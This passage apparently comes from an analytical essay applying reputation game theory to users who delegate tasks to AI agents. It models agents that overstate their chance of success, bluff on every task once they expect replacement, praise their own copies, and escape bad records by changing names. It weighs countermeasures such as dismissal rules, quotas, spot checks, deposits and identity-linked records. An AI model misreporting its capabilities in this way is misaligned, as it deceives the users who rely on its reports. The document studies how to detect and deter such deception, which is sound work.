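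The theory of long relationships is more encouraging than the two-round game, at least for the agent. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) summarizes classic results showing that a patient player can earn nearly as much as if it could commit to its preferred behaviour in advance. This holds if others think it might be the kind of player that always behaves that way, and if they can infer statistically what it has been doing. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a player that announces what it will do before each round and can build a reputation for keeping its word. Others can check each of those announcements against the action that follows, but they can't check a claimed success rate of 85% against a single task, because one failure doesn't disprove it.

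However, the agent may not prefer to be honest. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and the user knows that the agent bluffs on 55% of the hard ones. Its high reports still succeed just over 60% of the time, so she keeps delegating. The agent gets 78% of the tasks instead of the 50% it would get by reporting honestly, and she gains almost nothing by hiring it. A long and accurate record of the agent's behaviour can sustain this arrangement indefinitely.

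A principal can do better by committing to a rule. The user in the game decides each round whether to hire the agent, so she forgives a failure whenever the agent still looks worth hiring. If she instead promises to drop any agent after one failed high report, a bluff on a hard task earns one fee and has an 85% chance of ending the relationship. The agent then loses by bluffing if it expects more than about 1.2 further fees. An honest agent can expect nearly seven jobs before bad luck ends the relationship, so a patient agent would risk losing many future fees by bluffing. The rule is wasteful because it eventually drops every honest agent too. Judging a hundred results at once would drop fewer honest agents.

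A gentler approach is to set a quota on high reports. If the agent may make 50 high reports in 100 tasks, it earns 50 fees whichever tasks it picks, so even a slight preference for success leads it to pick the easy ones. But to set the quota, the user has to know how many tasks are easy for this agent, which is part of what she wanted to learn from it. *Keeping Experts Honest* surveys work on keeping an agent truthful over a long relationship, and notes that the models in this work assume the agent sees the truth perfectly. Language models often don't know their own chances of success that well.

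Future work can also serve as a reward. In *Repeated Delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) study an agent that wants to take on every project. The principal rewards restraint now by allowing some bad projects later, though it can't promise to do so indefinitely. A user could similarly reward a model for admitting that a job was too hard by giving it a marginal job later.

On a long project, a principal can schedule a review partway through. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) shows that the prospect of such a review can get an agent to reveal its project's quality at the start, even if the agent always wants more resources and isn't paid for honesty. When a model revises its estimate repeatedly, the principal also has to decide which estimate to judge. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider a principal who wants to hire only good forecasters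 and can't use payments. In the best test without randomness, the principal judges a single prediction, made at a well-chosen time.

### Payment by result, finer reports and checks on refused tasks

The flat fee makes bluffing unusually attractive. If the user paid only for success, a fee of about 0.118 would give the agent the same average income on easy tasks, but a bluff on a hard task would earn it 0.018 on average instead of 0.10. With the fragile reputation in the table, an able agent would then bluff every time only if the first round carried more than 80% of the weight, compared with 46% under the flat fee. Honesty would still not be an equilibrium, because the agent could earn that 0.018 without penalty. A contract that paid 0.16 for success and charged 0.24 for failure would remove the temptation, since a bluff would lose 0.18 on average, but a user who can collect that charge no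 longer has to rely on reputation.

Letting the agent report any percentage as its chance of success doesn't restore honesty either. If the user believed every number, she would expect the agent to fail 30% of the tasks it rated at 70%, and she would still attribute each failure to bad luck.

Checking refused tasks would do little to reduce bluffing in this game. In the equilibria where the user trusts high reports, every low report comes from a hard task, whichever agent makes it, so the user learns nothing more about the agent from the result of a refused task. Checks would matter where agents under-report, because an agent could no longer hide a likely failure by giving a low report and being turned down.

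Spot checks on delegated work are different, particularly when the user has no other way to tell whether the work succeeded. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) models an administrator who funds an agency and can pay to inspect its work. In the equilibrium they construct, the administrator inspects agencies with middling reputations, and a strategic agency that has survived an inspection diverts the money whenever nobody checks. A good record therefore doesn't make checks unnecessary, and in the confidence game, too, the agent with the best reputation bluffs most.

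### When the model changes but the record stays

Reputation gives an agent a reason to report its capabilities truthfully only if the same agent will later benefit from that reputation. An AI company can break this link by updating, copying or renaming a model.

After an update, the principal should separate the record's evidence about ability from its evidence about honesty. Ability depends on the weights, prompt and tools in use, so an update can change it immediately. If the company inflates reports by editing prompts, its record of honesty is still relevant after the update. If the model misreports because of a goal it acquired in training, the next version may lack that goal or have a different one.

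Suppose the old version solved 80 of 100 tasks and the new one has solved 10 of its first 20. Counting every result equally gives an estimate of 75%, and ignoring the old version gives 50%. Counting ten old tasks as one new task gives 18/30, or 60%. The principal can choose how much to discount the old results by rerunning some old tasks on the new version and seeing how much the results differ.

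An update can also create a last round, because a model that cares about its own future work has no reason to protect its reputation once it expects to be replaced. In the last round of the game, a strategic agent bluffs on everything. A company that plans beyond the current model still has a reason to keep its reports honest, but only if customers would trust the next model less because of this one's false reports.

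Copies with the same weights, prompt and tools should share a record, because each copy's results are evidence about the others. Separate records weaken the incentive to report truthfully. If a company runs ten copies under ten names, an exaggeration by one copy puts only a tenth of the company's future business at risk, and the copies can also praise one another.

This already happens in public registries of AI agents. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries whose contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that manipulation through fake identities was widespread on all three blockchains examined. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues that put the median cost of submitting a review at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent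 on BNB Chain. Removing suspect reviewers' feedback left 16% to 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

The most direct way for an agent to escape a bad record is to change its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can exploit its reputation with one dishonest act and then start again. The act pays if its immediate gain exceeds the value of the old reputation, minus the value of a fresh start, plus the cost of restarting. Suppose a provider expects $1,000 in future profit under its current name and $700 under a new one, which costs $50 to set up. Cheating and restarting would cost it $350, so it comes out ahead if it can gain $400 by overclaiming on a single job. A better reputation raises the cost of cheating, but it also attracts larger jobs, which make cheating more tempting.

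In this example, a deposit of more than $50 that the provider would forfeit for misconduct would remove the temptation. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive. But a provider's patience can't replace a deposit when its record is easy to erase. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a player can erase past actions from its record, and if erasing is easy enough, even a very patient opportunist gains almost nothing from building a reputation.

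*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person and giving each person at most one basic credential. Customers could then ignore endorsements that trace back to the same owner, and a bad record would still count against an owner who took a new name. Without such a link, customers have to treat every newcomer as a possible cheat using a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as an inherent social drawback of easily created pseudonyms, because honest newcomers must also "pay their dues". A new AI model might have to start with small jobs that the principal can check, even if its first report of a 90% chance of success is true.
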